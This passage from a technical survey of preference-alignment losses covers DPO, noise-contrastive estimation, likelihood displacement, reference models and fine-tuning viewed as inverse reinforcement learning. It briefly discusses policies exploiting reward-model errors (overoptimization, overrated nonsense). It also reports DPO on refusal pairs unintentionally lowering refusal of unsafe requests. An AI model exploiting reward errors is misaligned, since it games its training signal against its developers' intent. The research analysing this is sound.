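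Chen, Liu and colleagues also prove that the estimated gradient of log Z is unbiased if y₀ comes from the model itself, and use this to explain why training on fresh responses works well. But maximum likelihood requires y₀ to come from the target. If y₀ were simply a draw from the model, the two terms of the gradient would cancel on average and the policy would learn nothing. Their online method learns because it draws several responses and treats the best as y₀. It scored 72.6% on AlpacaEval 2, the same as online DPO with randomly chosen rejected responses, and 77.7% against online DPO's 73.3% on Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended questions.

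### Which divergence a loss minimizes

InfoNCA minimizes the KL divergence from the reward's distribution over a list to the policy's. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, studied the same loss as a generalization of DPO. They proved that, for lists drawn from the supervised model, its gradient approaches that of the forward KL from the tilted distribution to the policy as K grows. The usual alignment objective minimizes the reverse KL. Their method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), therefore exchanges the two distributions:

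KL(policy's distribution over the list ‖ reward's distribution over the list)

In the limit of long lists, EXO changes the policy in the same direction as reinforcement learning on the penalized objective, without sampling from the policy during training.

Minimizing KL in either direction gives the tilted distribution if the policy can represent it. Suppose instead that a policy writes two tokens independently, each "a" or "b", with the same probability of "a" both times. The target gives "aa" and "bb" probability 0.48 each, and "ab" and "ba" 0.02 each. Forward KL is lowest when "a" has probability ½, so half of the policy's responses are "ab" or "ba", which together have only 4% of the target's probability. Reverse KL is lowest when the policy writes either "aa" or "bb" about 89% of the time and almost never writes the other.

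On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred EXO's output to the human-preferred summaries 55% of the time when training used pairs, compared with 30.5% for DPO. When training used a reward model, the rates were 64% for EXO, 52% for PPO and 41% for the generalized DPO loss. The comparison on pairs doesn't isolate the effect of the KL's direction, because EXO also smooths the labels. It does this because reverse KL is infinite against a label of zero or one, and the smoothing also keeps the implicit reward gap finite. In tests by Chen, Liu and colleagues, EXO did worse than DPO on two models (21.8% and 26.5%) and about equally well on the third (64.8%).

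Pang, Xiong and Zhou (2024), in *ARM*, prefer forward KL because they expect reverse KL to cause mode collapse. They draw responses from the supervised model and resample them with probability proportional to exp(r/β), which approximates sampling from the tilted distribution. Maximum likelihood on these samples minimizes the forward KL directly. It did worse than PPO on all three of their datasets. On summaries, for example, its win rate was 57.2%, compared with 63.5% for PPO. Training on pairs of the same kind of sample, with a DPO loss and the reward model's preference probabilities as labels, reached 71.0%. The direction of the KL alone does not explain these results.

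Chennakesavalu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Energy Rank Alignment*, fit a different target. Their objective is average reward plus T times entropy, minus γT times the KL divergence from the reference model, so the policy's randomness and its closeness to the reference model have separate controls. The optimum is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^(γ/(1+γ)) × exp(r(x, y) / (T(1 + γ))) / Z(x)

At γ = 0 this is a Boltzmann distribution without a reference model. With T = γ = 1 and the usual reference probabilities, the target probabilities of A, B and C are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.43. The loss is the forward KL divergence from the target's probability of picking y over y′, π*(y) / (π*(y) + π*(y′)), to the policy's probability of the same choice, averaged over pairs drawn from the reference model. If the two probabilities match for every pair, the ratios between response probabilities also match, so the policy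 equals the target. The proof requires the policy and the reference model to give positive probability to the same responses.

The team's main application was generating molecules with chosen properties. Without the reference term (γ = 0), the generator still produced varied and mostly usable molecules when unprompted, but when it had to modify a given molecule, fewer than 25% of its outputs were chemically valid. In a test on language, rewards from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model cut a 13-billion-parameter model's rate of unsafe responses by more than 90% from an initial 5.4%. DPO earned more reward but tended to collapse onto a few outputs, although the team notes that it had not tuned DPO thoroughly.

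### Judgments in place of origins

In noise-contrastive estimation, a label records which distribution a sample came from. The researcher did the sampling, so the label is correct and Bayes' rule gives the log-odds exactly. In preference data, both responses usually come from the same model and a judge picks the better one. Neither is a draw from the tilted distribution, and the density of the rejected responses is often unknown.

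The unknown density does not affect the preference odds. If both responses come from a distribution q and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that y beats y′ are exp(r(y) − r(y′)). The probability of drawing the pair, q(y) q(y′), is the same whichever response wins, so it cancels. NCE with one noise sample gives odds of the same form, but there the form follows from Bayes' rule, while for preference data it is an assumption about how people judge.

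Labels can also be wrong. *PORT* (2026) considers data in which each label flips with a fixed probability, and data in which errors concentrate on pairs that are hard to tell apart. If each label has a 10% chance of flipping, the fitted gaps between A and B and between B and C both shrink from 1 to 0.78. The fitted gap between A and C is 1.42, but the other two add up to about 1.55, so no set of rewards fits all three.

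Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, stay closer to NCE. They always prefer text from the dataset and reject synthetic text, for example text written by the model or truncated. If the rejected responses came from the reference model and β were 1, this would be ranking NCE and the best policy would match the human text. They use β = 5, which at the optimum moves the log-odds between two responses only a fifth of the way from the reference model to the data. On a set of instructions with human answers, GPT-3.5 preferred a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to the human ones 50.5% of the time after further next-token training, and 56.0% after training with labels that only separated dataset text from synthetic text. Ranking the synthetic answers by their similarity to the human one, a measure of quality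 that ordinary NCE does not use, raised this to 64.3% and accounted for more than half of the gain.

More of the theory holds when a team samples responses from the reference model and scores each with a reward model. The noise density is known, the noise covers every response the reference model can produce, and the scores provide soft labels without random errors. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy, InfoNCA then recovers the tilted distribution for any K of at least two. This holds even if the responses come from other models, as in UltraFeedback, provided they cover the same range. NCA, however, needs samples from the reference model because its weights estimate Z(x).

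This guarantee concerns the reward model's scores, so it does not protect against errors in them. Small lists can still give poor results because they rarely include good responses that the reference model seldom generates. The guarantee describes only the minimum of the loss, not how a network's probabilities change during training.

### When the preferred response loses probability

A preference loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose the preferred response's probability drops from 0.20 to 0.10 and the rejected response's from 0.30 to 0.05. The ratio of preferred to rejected triples, so the DPO loss at β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.29, but the remaining 0.85 of the probability is now on responses outside the comparison. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

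The probability of a preferred response sometimes should fall, because the tilted distribution lowers the probability of any response whose reward is below β log Z(x). For example, B beats A in 73% of comparisons, but at β = 0.5 the tilted distribution lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.16 because C has an even higher reward. Razin and colleagues therefore distinguish benign displacement, where probability moves to responses that are just as good, from catastrophic displacement, where it moves to much worse ones.

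The loss permits displacement but does not by itself cause it. If every response had its own adjustable logit, a DPO step on one pair would raise the preferred response's logit by some amount η and lower the rejected response's logit by the same amount. The log-probability of the preferred response would then change by η × (1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l)), which is always positive.

In a network, responses share parameters. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector and a hidden vector h that represents the text so far. DPO moves h in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" (2, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h along (−1, −1), which changes the three logits in proportion to −1, −3 and +1. "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both. If the model began with probabilities of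 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", "No" becomes less likely. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the preferred token's logit, so this displacement occurs only when the change in h has the stronger effect.

Razin and colleagues observed this in three models with one to eight billion parameters, training each on a single prompt with one-token answers. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to an average low of 0.01. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. IPO, which bounds the implicit reward gap, had the same problem.

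For longer responses, their theory predicts more displacement when the two responses have similar hidden vectors. They measure this with the CHES score:

(sum of hidden vectors for y_w) · (sum of hidden vectors for y_l) − ‖sum of hidden vectors for y_w‖²

They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The preferred responses lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability when the score was low. The number of edits between the two responses, which earlier work had proposed as an explanation, did not predict the effect.

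Their most serious example involves training models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses per prompt from the model itself and labeled refusals as better. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so the two responses in those pairs were very similar. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused only 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma 2B's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. NCE's theory fits best when both responses are sampled from the reference model, but here that sampling produced pairs from which the models learned to refuse less often.

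These results seem to conflict with the advice to use hard negatives. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested near-copies by swapping two tokens in the preferred response and using the result as the rejected one. DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 1.1%. When the near-copy was only one of several candidates, MC-PO reached 29.0% and DPO with a randomly chosen rejected response reached 23.6%. A useful hard negative therefore has to differ from the preferred response in substance.

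### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to change the data. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Filtering worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, so it discards most of the data. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less than filtering did.

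Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, the policy can move probability to the best response outside the dataset without a penalty. If that response has reward r_max, the optimum for a response y in the dataset is

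π(y) / π_ref(y) = exp((r(y) − r_max) / β − 1)

which is at most 1/e, or 0.37, whenever r_max is at least r(y). If the data compare only A and B, then at β = 1 they fall from 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.02 and 0.04, and C gets the other 0.93. This shows what the loss allows, not what training will find.

The KL penalty sums π_ref × t log t, where t is the ratio π / π_ref. The factor 1/e arises because t log t is lowest at t = 1/e. Pipano and colleagues replace t log t with (log t)² / 2, which is lowest at t = 1. In the loss, (log t) / t then replaces log t, so the pull back toward the reference model grows as a response loses probability. On Reddit summaries, their loss reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

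Other methods weaken the push against the rejected response. When the preferred response is already twice as probable as the rejected one, removing a given amount of probability from the rejected response improves the ratio about twice as much as adding it to the preferred one. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) limits the influence of rejected responses for this kind of reason. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the weight of individual rejected tokens when penalizing them would interfere with the preferred behavior. In models that handle images and text, *ACPO* (2026) found that DPO raised the implicit reward of preferred responses at first but lowered it after about 1,000 steps. An asymmetric constraint kept that reward steady.

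Other methods control the absolute likelihood of responses directly, as NCA does. *SLIME* (2026) adds the log-likelihood of the preferred response to the objective and penalizes very low probabilities for rejected tokens, since rejected text is often fluent and partly correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) looks for small parameter changes that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. These methods make sense when the preferred response is a correct solution or a needed refusal. When it is only the better of two mediocre answers, they can raise the likelihood of a response that the tilted distribution would make less likely.

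## From 2024: sequence energies and next-token policies

A reward model scores a complete response, while a language model assigns probabilities one token at a time. Both can describe the same distribution if each token's logit accounts for everything that may follow it. As a result, ordinary next-token training on demonstrations already fits the same energy-based model as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

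### Logits as soft action values

DPO treats a whole response as a single action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived it again for text that grows token by token. Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, and s′ is the text with that token appended. With a KL penalty of weight β, the soft Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V(s′)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

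where V is zero once the response has ended. The second line is a softmax of Q/β, and a language model computes its probabilities as a softmax of its logits. We can therefore read β times the logits as soft action values and solve the first line for the reward. Every language model is the optimal policy for some reward in this sense, though not necessarily for a sensible one. The reward also depends on an arbitrary choice. Adding a constant to all the logits in one context leaves the policy unchanged but gives a shaped version of the reward.

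Combining the two lines gives the implicit reward of a single token:

β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Over a whole response, all the soft values cancel except the one at the prompt, which is β log Z(x), and the DPO loss follows as before.

If the reward arrives only at the end, an earlier token's implicit reward is the change in soft value that the token causes. Training on judgments of whole responses could therefore teach a model which tokens made a response worse. Rafailov and colleagues looked for this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. The wrong tokens received low implicit rewards, while those of the other tokens hardly changed. The paper illustrates this effect with a few examples but does not measure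 it.

The derivation also implies that searching for the most probable response under the optimal policy is the same as searching for the one with the highest sum of reward and β log π_ref. On 256 test prompts, a beam search that kept five partial summaries at a time raised win rates by 10–15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became very long and win rates fell, which Rafailov and colleagues read as a sign of overoptimization.

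They also offer a reason why preferred responses lose probability under DPO. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the implicit reward equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. In the three-response example at β = 1, the average is −0.33. Teams often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so that its samples resemble them. The preferred responses must then lose log-probability on average, so some of the decline follows from the objective. The identity does not determine which responses gain the lost probability.

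### Converting rewards into logits

Blondel and colleagues reached the same equations in December 2025 from the chain rule of probability, in a paper that they later presented at the ICML 2026 conference. They set the temperature to one and count any reference term as part of the reward. If q(s, a) is the logit of token a in context s, an autoregressive model matches an energy-based model exactly when

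q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), where V(s′) = log Σ exp(q(s′, a′))

and the sum runs over the tokens a′ that may come next. For the last token, q is simply r. Going backward from the end determines every logit, so each reward function on tokens corresponds to exactly one set of logits, and vice versa.

Suppose the vocabulary is "a" and "b" and every response has exactly two tokens. The reward for the first token is 1 if it is "a" and 0 if it is "b". The table gives the rewards for the second token and the resulting logits.

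| Text so far | Next token | Reward | Soft value after it | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | a | 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| nothing | b | 0 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.69 |
| a | a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| a | b | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| b | a | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| b | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The soft value after "b" is log(e² + e⁰), or 2.13, which makes "b" the more likely first token even though "a" has the higher immediate reward. The model picks "b" first with probability 0.69 and then "a" with probability 0.88, so the response "ba" has probability 0.61. The sequence-level calculation gives the same probability. The total rewards of "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" are 1, 0, 2 and 0, their exponentials sum to 12.11, and e²/12.11 is 0.61. If the logits were just the immediate rewards, the model would start with "a" 73% of the time, and "ba" would have probability 0.24.

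The policy does not depend on how the total reward is divided between the two tokens. If all of the reward were assigned to the second token, the logits after "a" would be 1 and 0 instead of 0 and −1, but every probability in the table would stay the same.

To get rewards from logits, we subtract the soft value of the next context: r(s, a) = q(s, a) − V(s′). If we use log-probabilities as logits, their exponentials sum to one in every context, so every soft value is zero and each token's reward is its log-probability. In this sense, any language model is an energy-based model with log-probability as the reward and a partition function of one. Finding the logits for a reward that someone else has specified is difficult.

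### Costs and errors

Recovering the rewards along one response from the logits takes one sum over the vocabulary per token, or on the order of V × T operations for vocabulary size V and length T. Computing the logits from a reward takes on the order of V^T operations. Ziebart and colleagues could do the corresponding calculation for taxi routes because many routes pass through the same junction, so they needed only one value per junction. Texts never merge in this way, since each context has a single predecessor. Blondel and colleagues note that contexts would merge if a model used only the last W tokens, which would reduce the calculation to about T × V^(W+1) operations, but modern context windows are too long for this to help.

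Dai and Du describe an autoregressive model as a sampler in which a network has learned the effect of summing over all later tokens, instead of calculating the sum. The model lacks an explicit energy for the complete output, so adding another reward requires new soft values, which are not the sum of the old ones.

A trained network will get the logits slightly wrong. If no logit is off by more than ε, Blondel and colleagues prove that

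KL(energy-based model ‖ policy) ≤ 2Tε

The proof bounds the divergence at each token by 2ε and adds up the tokens. With ε = 0.1 and 100 tokens, the bound is 20 nats, which guarantees very little. The bound is loose when errors are small, because the divergence between two softmax distributions grows with the square of the error in the logits. The divergence cannot exceed ε²/2 per token, or 0.5 nats for the whole response. The more serious problem is that the maximum covers every possible context, including ones that never occur in training.

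The experiments used languages small enough to compute everything exactly. One had eight tokens and sequences of length four, giving 4,096 sequences, and the other had four tokens and sequences of length eight, giving 65,536. One transformer, the energy-based model, read each sequence in both directions and gave it a single score, while another predicted it from left to right. Their loss curves were similar throughout training and approached the same minimum. The left-to-right model's logits came close to the energy-based model's scores only after the conversion. This held for networks with 3,633 and 76,609 parameters. When the target distribution put almost all its probability on one sequence, the models' distributions still converged but the logits did not. The training loss weighted every possible sequence by its true probability, so the tests do not show how either model would generalize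 from a sample.

### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

The maximum-entropy formula of 2008, exp(r(τ))/Z, is only an approximation when actions have random outcomes. Appending a token to a text has only one possible outcome, so the formula is exact for a single response. In a conversation it is again an approximation, because the user's replies are random.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. Blondel and colleagues prove that when the reward and the logits can be any functions, the sequence-level energy model and the next-token policy have the same minimum loss, and a solution for one can be converted into a solution for the other. Supervised fine-tuning therefore solves the inverse problem without computing Z(x) or running an inner loop of reinforcement learning. The reward it finds is the policy's log-probability,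 up to shaping, so it contains no information that the policy lacks. The reward of Ziebart and colleagues was more constrained because it had to fit all routes using the same 22 features.

This result bears on a dispute about planning. Critics argue that next-token training is short-sighted, because the model only has to predict the next token, always from correct earlier ones. Blondel and colleagues reply that at the minimum of the loss, the logits already include the value of all continuations, so failures to plan come from not reaching that minimum. But those values may be much harder for a left-to-right network to learn than a score for a finished text.

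*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already treated fine-tuning on demonstrations as minimizing a divergence from the expert. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved an equivalence with inverse soft Q-learning, a method from 2021 that fits soft action values directly to demonstrations. Without discounting or an extra penalty on the reward, its objective for one demonstration is

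Σ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)) − V(s₀) = Σ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)) = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The right-hand side is the log-likelihood that supervised fine-tuning maximizes. The first step only regroups the soft values, which works because the last one is zero.

### What the explicit version gained

If the two methods have the same optimum, an explicit reward can help only by changing the objective or by working better with limited data. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) found that plain supervised fine-tuning was enough to match and even exceed the demonstrator on a harmlessness task, as scored by a separate reward model.

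Li and colleagues extracted a reward from a fine-tuned model and used it for further reinforcement learning on the same 100,000 prompts. Log-probabilities are never positive, so maximizing their sum favors short responses. The team therefore subtracted the log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

In tests on four models of four to eight billion parameters and three sets of prompts, GPT-4o chose the resulting policies' responses over the fine-tuned models' responses in 55.2% to 66.8% of comparisons. When the reward was log π_SFT alone, it did so in 40.3% to 50.6%.

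The equivalence explains the failure of the plain reward better than the success of the corrected one. Maximizing log π_SFT plus entropy just returns the fine-tuned model. With the halfway checkpoint subtracted and a KL penalty toward the fine-tuned model, the optimum is proportional to

π_SFT(y | x) × (π_SFT(y | x) / π_half(y | x))^(1/β)

This extrapolates the change made in the second half of fine-tuning. That may well be useful, but it is a different target from the distribution of the demonstrations.

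Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the objective openly. For each token in the data, they minimize

−log π(a | s) + λ (V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′))²

where γ is a discount factor. V(s) + log π(a | s) is the token's logit, so the quantity in parentheses is the immediate reward that the logits imply. The method is maximum likelihood with a penalty on large rewards, and setting λ to zero recovers supervised fine-tuning.

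On summarization, translation and school mathematics, with models of up to three billion parameters, the penalty slightly improved task performance and more clearly increased the diversity of outputs. It also prevented the overfitting that occurred with maximum likelihood on small subsets of a summarization dataset. It lengthened an update from 189 to 196 milliseconds for the smallest model and from 1,031 to 1,355 milliseconds for the largest. Adding the model's own samples to training made outputs more diverse but barely improved accuracy, and generating the samples often took longer than the update itself. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that a model that can only append tokens cannot undo a mistake, so it has little to learn from seeing its own mistakes. GAIL, an adversarial method, was hard to stabilize.

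The learned rewards differed more than the policies did. In a version that included some of the model's own samples, the rank correlation between a generated summary's total reward and its word overlap with the human summary was 0.64. The correlation with quality was 0.43 for translation and only 0.17 for mathematics. The rewards implied by maximum likelihood had correlations close to zero, possibly because maximum likelihood leaves the constant in each context's logits undetermined, whereas the penalty fixes it.

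### Matching features of whole responses

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, returned to the idea of matching average features, which Ziebart and colleagues had used for routes. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), a summary of the work, they accept that perfect next-token training would recover the true distribution. Real models have some remaining error, however, and it can accumulate when a model continues its own text. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), minimizes

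average over prompts of ‖E_π[φ(x, y)] − E_data[φ(x, y)]‖²

where φ(x, y) is a long list of numbers taken from three layers of a frozen copy of the initial model as it reads the prompt and response. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and response yⱼ earns the reward

2 φ(x, yⱼ) · φ(x, y*) − 2 φ(x, yⱼ) · (average of φ over the other generated responses)

where y* is the response in the data. The first term favors resemblance to the data, and the second discourages the policy from producing the same thing every time. No verifier or preference model is necessary.

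If we add a KL penalty, the optimum is π_ref(y | x) exp(θₓ · φ(x, y)) / Z(x), where θₓ is a list of weights on the features φ(x, y) for prompt x. This tilted distribution gives the method its name, but the experiments leave out the KL penalty, and training never estimates θₓ or Z(x). Maximum-entropy methods use entropy to choose among distributions with the same average features. EBFT instead relies on the features being rich enough that only one distribution matches their averages, which Jelassi and colleagues consider plausible but do not prove.

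They compared it with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning that rewards code for passing its unit tests. The table gives the best results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, after training on 100,000 programming questions. Accuracy is for a single attempt, in which the model picks the most likely token at each step, or for the best of 16 attempts.

| Method | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy, best of 16 | Cross-entropy on held-out data | Feature-matching loss |
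|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Unit-test reward | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

EBFT was about as accurate as training on unit tests, but it didn't worsen the model's fit to the dataset's reference solutions as that training did. When trained on raw code without tests, it solved 52.4% of problems with one sampled attempt at each, compared with 46.7% for supervised fine-tuning. On translation, it scored 0.725 on COMET, an automatic quality measure, compared with 0.717 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.697 for reinforcement learning.

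Surprisingly, EBFT reached a lower cross-entropy on held-out data than supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes cross-entropy directly. EBFT usually includes a small cross-entropy term, but it reached about 0.25 even without one. Jelassi and colleagues point out that their rescaled features make the loss approximate a KL divergence when the model is already close to the data. This explains why the two objectives agree, but not why EBFT does better. One possibility is that it overfits less.

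It is also unclear how much the content of the features matters. A feature network with random weights did only modestly worse, and a larger pretrained one did no better. Rescaling the features had a much larger effect. The gains persisted in models with three and seven billion parameters, but each training response was only eight tokens long. Each update is also slower than in supervised fine-tuning because it requires generating responses.

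## From 2024: what the reference model does

Most of the alignment losses described so far compare the policy with a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the supervised model that training starts from. The reference model serves several purposes, which researchers began to separate in 2024 by replacing it, updating it during training, or leaving it out.

### Four roles for one model

In maximum-entropy modeling, the reference model is the base measure, the distribution that the exponentiated reward reweights. The choice of base is mostly a matter of convenience, because the fitted reward adjusts to it. If Deng and colleagues had built their residual model on another language model, the best reward would have changed but the resulting distribution would not have. In alignment, however, labelers' judgments determine the differences in reward, so changing the reference model changes the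 target distribution. Replacing π_ref with π_new has the same effect as adding β log(π_new / π_ref) to the reward.

In the Bayesian reading, the reference model is a prior. It represents what we know about good responses before we see any preferences, and it should stay fixed while we take those preferences into account.

Noise-contrastive estimation uses the reference model as the noise distribution, which generates the responses that training contrasts with good ones. The model that generated the responses in the preference data also determines where the fitted reward is accurate.

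In control theory and reinforcement learning, it limits how far training may move the policy from behavior that is known to work.

Suppose a team wants to train a small supervised model and has access to a stronger model from another developer, along with comparisons of responses from a dozen other models. The best prior is the stronger model. The noise distribution is the mixture of the dozen models, and useful noise resembles good responses without matching them exactly. To limit movement, the team should use the small model itself, or later a recent version of the policy. Any of these will do as a base measure if it gives some probability to every response that matters.

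Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, consider it a defect that the optimal policy changes with the reference model, because an aligned policy should reflect people's preferences alone. Their analysis leaves out the KL penalty, so the reference model matters only as the source of the responses that the policy has to beat. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Then A is the best reply to a model that mostly writes B, and C is the best reply to one that mostly writes A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest reward is best against every opponent, so this dependence disappears, but the dependence that comes from the KL penalty remains. On the Bayesian reading, the KL dependence is intended, because comparisons cover few of the possible responses and the prior has to supply the rest.

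### How much reward a rare response needs

Suppose the reference model gives a response probability p, and every other response has a reward lower by d. Under the tilted distribution, the odds of that response against all the others together are

p / (1 − p) × exp(d / β)

The odds are even when the lead d equals β log((1 − p) / p), where p is the response's probability under the reference model. If p is one in a million, the required lead is about 13.8β. Making the response a thousand times rarer adds another 6.9β.

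Under the Bradley-Terry model, each of these leads corresponds to a win rate. At β = 1, the response could lose only about one comparison in a million. At β = 0.1, the required lead is 1.38, which means winning 80% of comparisons, and at β = 0.01 it is 0.138, which means winning 53%. Almost any single long response is rarer than one in a million, so the calculation is more informative for a whole class of responses, such as all those in the wrong language.

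A small β therefore gives little protection against errors in the reward. If the reward model overrates a kind of nonsense by 1.38 and the reference model writes it once in a million responses, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 writes it in half of its responses. Training may never reach this policy, because a policy that starts from the reference model would produce such nonsense only about twice in its first two million samples.

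### Swapping the reference model in DPO

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied both β and the reference model. They trained two supervised 7B models on UltraFeedback, one based on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, based on Llama 2. They measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

With the usual reference model, the best β was well below the common setting of 0.1. The Mistral model's win rate was 14.0% at β = 0.1, 16.3% at 0.01 and 12.4% at 0.005. Tulu 2 did best at 0.02, with 10.5%, and degenerated at 0.005. As β fell, a small number of tokens changed probability far more than the others. The end token lost the most probability, so responses grew longer. A penalty on the probability of whole responses does not prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

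The team then used stronger models as the reference while still starting training from the original supervised models. This separates the prior from the starting point. The table gives the win rate at the best β for each combination.

| Reference model | Reference model's own win rate | Mistral 7B after DPO | Tulu 2 7B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervised model itself | 7.6% (Mistral), 8.5% (Tulu) | 16.3% | 10.5% |
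| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.6% | 20.3% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4% | 15.4% | 11.2% |

If only the quality of the prior mattered, Llama 3 would have been the best reference for both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model must also be similar to the model being trained. The two Mistral models share a pretrained base. Tulu 2 and Llama 3 come from related families but use different tokenizers. Two models and two stronger references are thin evidence for a general rule. With about 800 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly one percentage point, so Tulu 2's gain from Llama 3 could be due to chance.

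The best β rose to 1 with the references that helped, as expected if a better prior should get more weight. With Mistral Instruct as the reference, the Mistral model still reached 18.7% at β = 10. At a β this large, the implicit rewards can fit the labels while the policy's log-ratios stay close to those of the reference model. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from imitating the stronger model, and less from the preferences.

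### When the reference model prefers the rejected response

In February 2026, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, examined pairs in which the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. Write Δ for log(π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)) and Δ_ref for the same quantity under the reference model. In this notation, DPO's weight on a pair is

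σ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref))

Suppose β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ = −1. The policy still makes the rejected response e times as probable as the preferred one, but it has improved on the reference model by 2, so the weight has fallen to 0.12. A loss without a reference model would give the pair a weight of 0.73. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. A better reference model reduces the problem but does not remove it. Even a preference-trained reference model assigned the rejected response a higher probability in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

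Their method, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative. When this was the only change to DPO, the trained policy gave the preferred response the higher probability in 60.4% of evaluation pairs, compared with 55.9% for DPO. It also won 55.9% of direct comparisons with the DPO model. The full method also uses a stronger reference model and a constant margin. It beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points across two Llama 3 models and both kinds of AlpacaEval 2 win rate. Clipping Δ_ref alone accounted for 4.7 of those points.

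Whether DPO stops too early depends on what the reference model is for. If the true reward gap in the example is 1, the tilted distribution has a log-ratio of −3 + 1 = −2, so the optimal policy still prefers the rejected response. In Bayesian terms, one label has not outweighed a strong prior. But the prior may be strong for a poor reason, since longer responses usually have lower probability regardless of quality. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that clipping amplifies the error when a label is wrong and the reference model is right.

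A policy that ranks more pairs correctly does not necessarily generate better text. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the Mistral policy ranked 49.5% of validation pairs correctly at β = 0.1 and 70.4% at β = 0.005, but its win rate was lower at β = 0.005.

### Reference models that move

If the reference model's purpose is to limit how far the policy moves, we can update it to follow the policy, but this changes the target distribution. Suppose we tilt the reference model by exp(r/β), use the result as the new reference and tilt again with the same reward. We get π_ref × exp(2r/β), up to normalization, which is the same as one round at β/2. A Bayesian would object that the second round counts the same evidence twice.

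Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, replace the fixed reference with an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters. After each step,

θ_anchor ← η θ_anchor + (1 − η) θ

where θ is the policy's current parameters and η is slightly below one. They analyze what happens when the gradient g of the reward changes slowly and the KL divergence is approximately quadratic. In a direction where the divergence has curvature λ, with learning rate α, the distance between the policy and the anchor settles at

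αg / (1 − η + αβλ)

provided αβλ is less than 1 + η. With a fixed reference, η = 1, and the policy stops at a distance of g/(βλ). With η below one the distance also settles, but the anchor keeps moving and the policy moves with it. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves without limiting how far it can go.

Zhang and Ba trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The moving anchor raised its average accuracy on seven datasets from 31.2% to 34.8%. It also raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%. Answers in these tasks can be checked, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit errors in a learned reward. Limiting the speed of training may therefore be enough.

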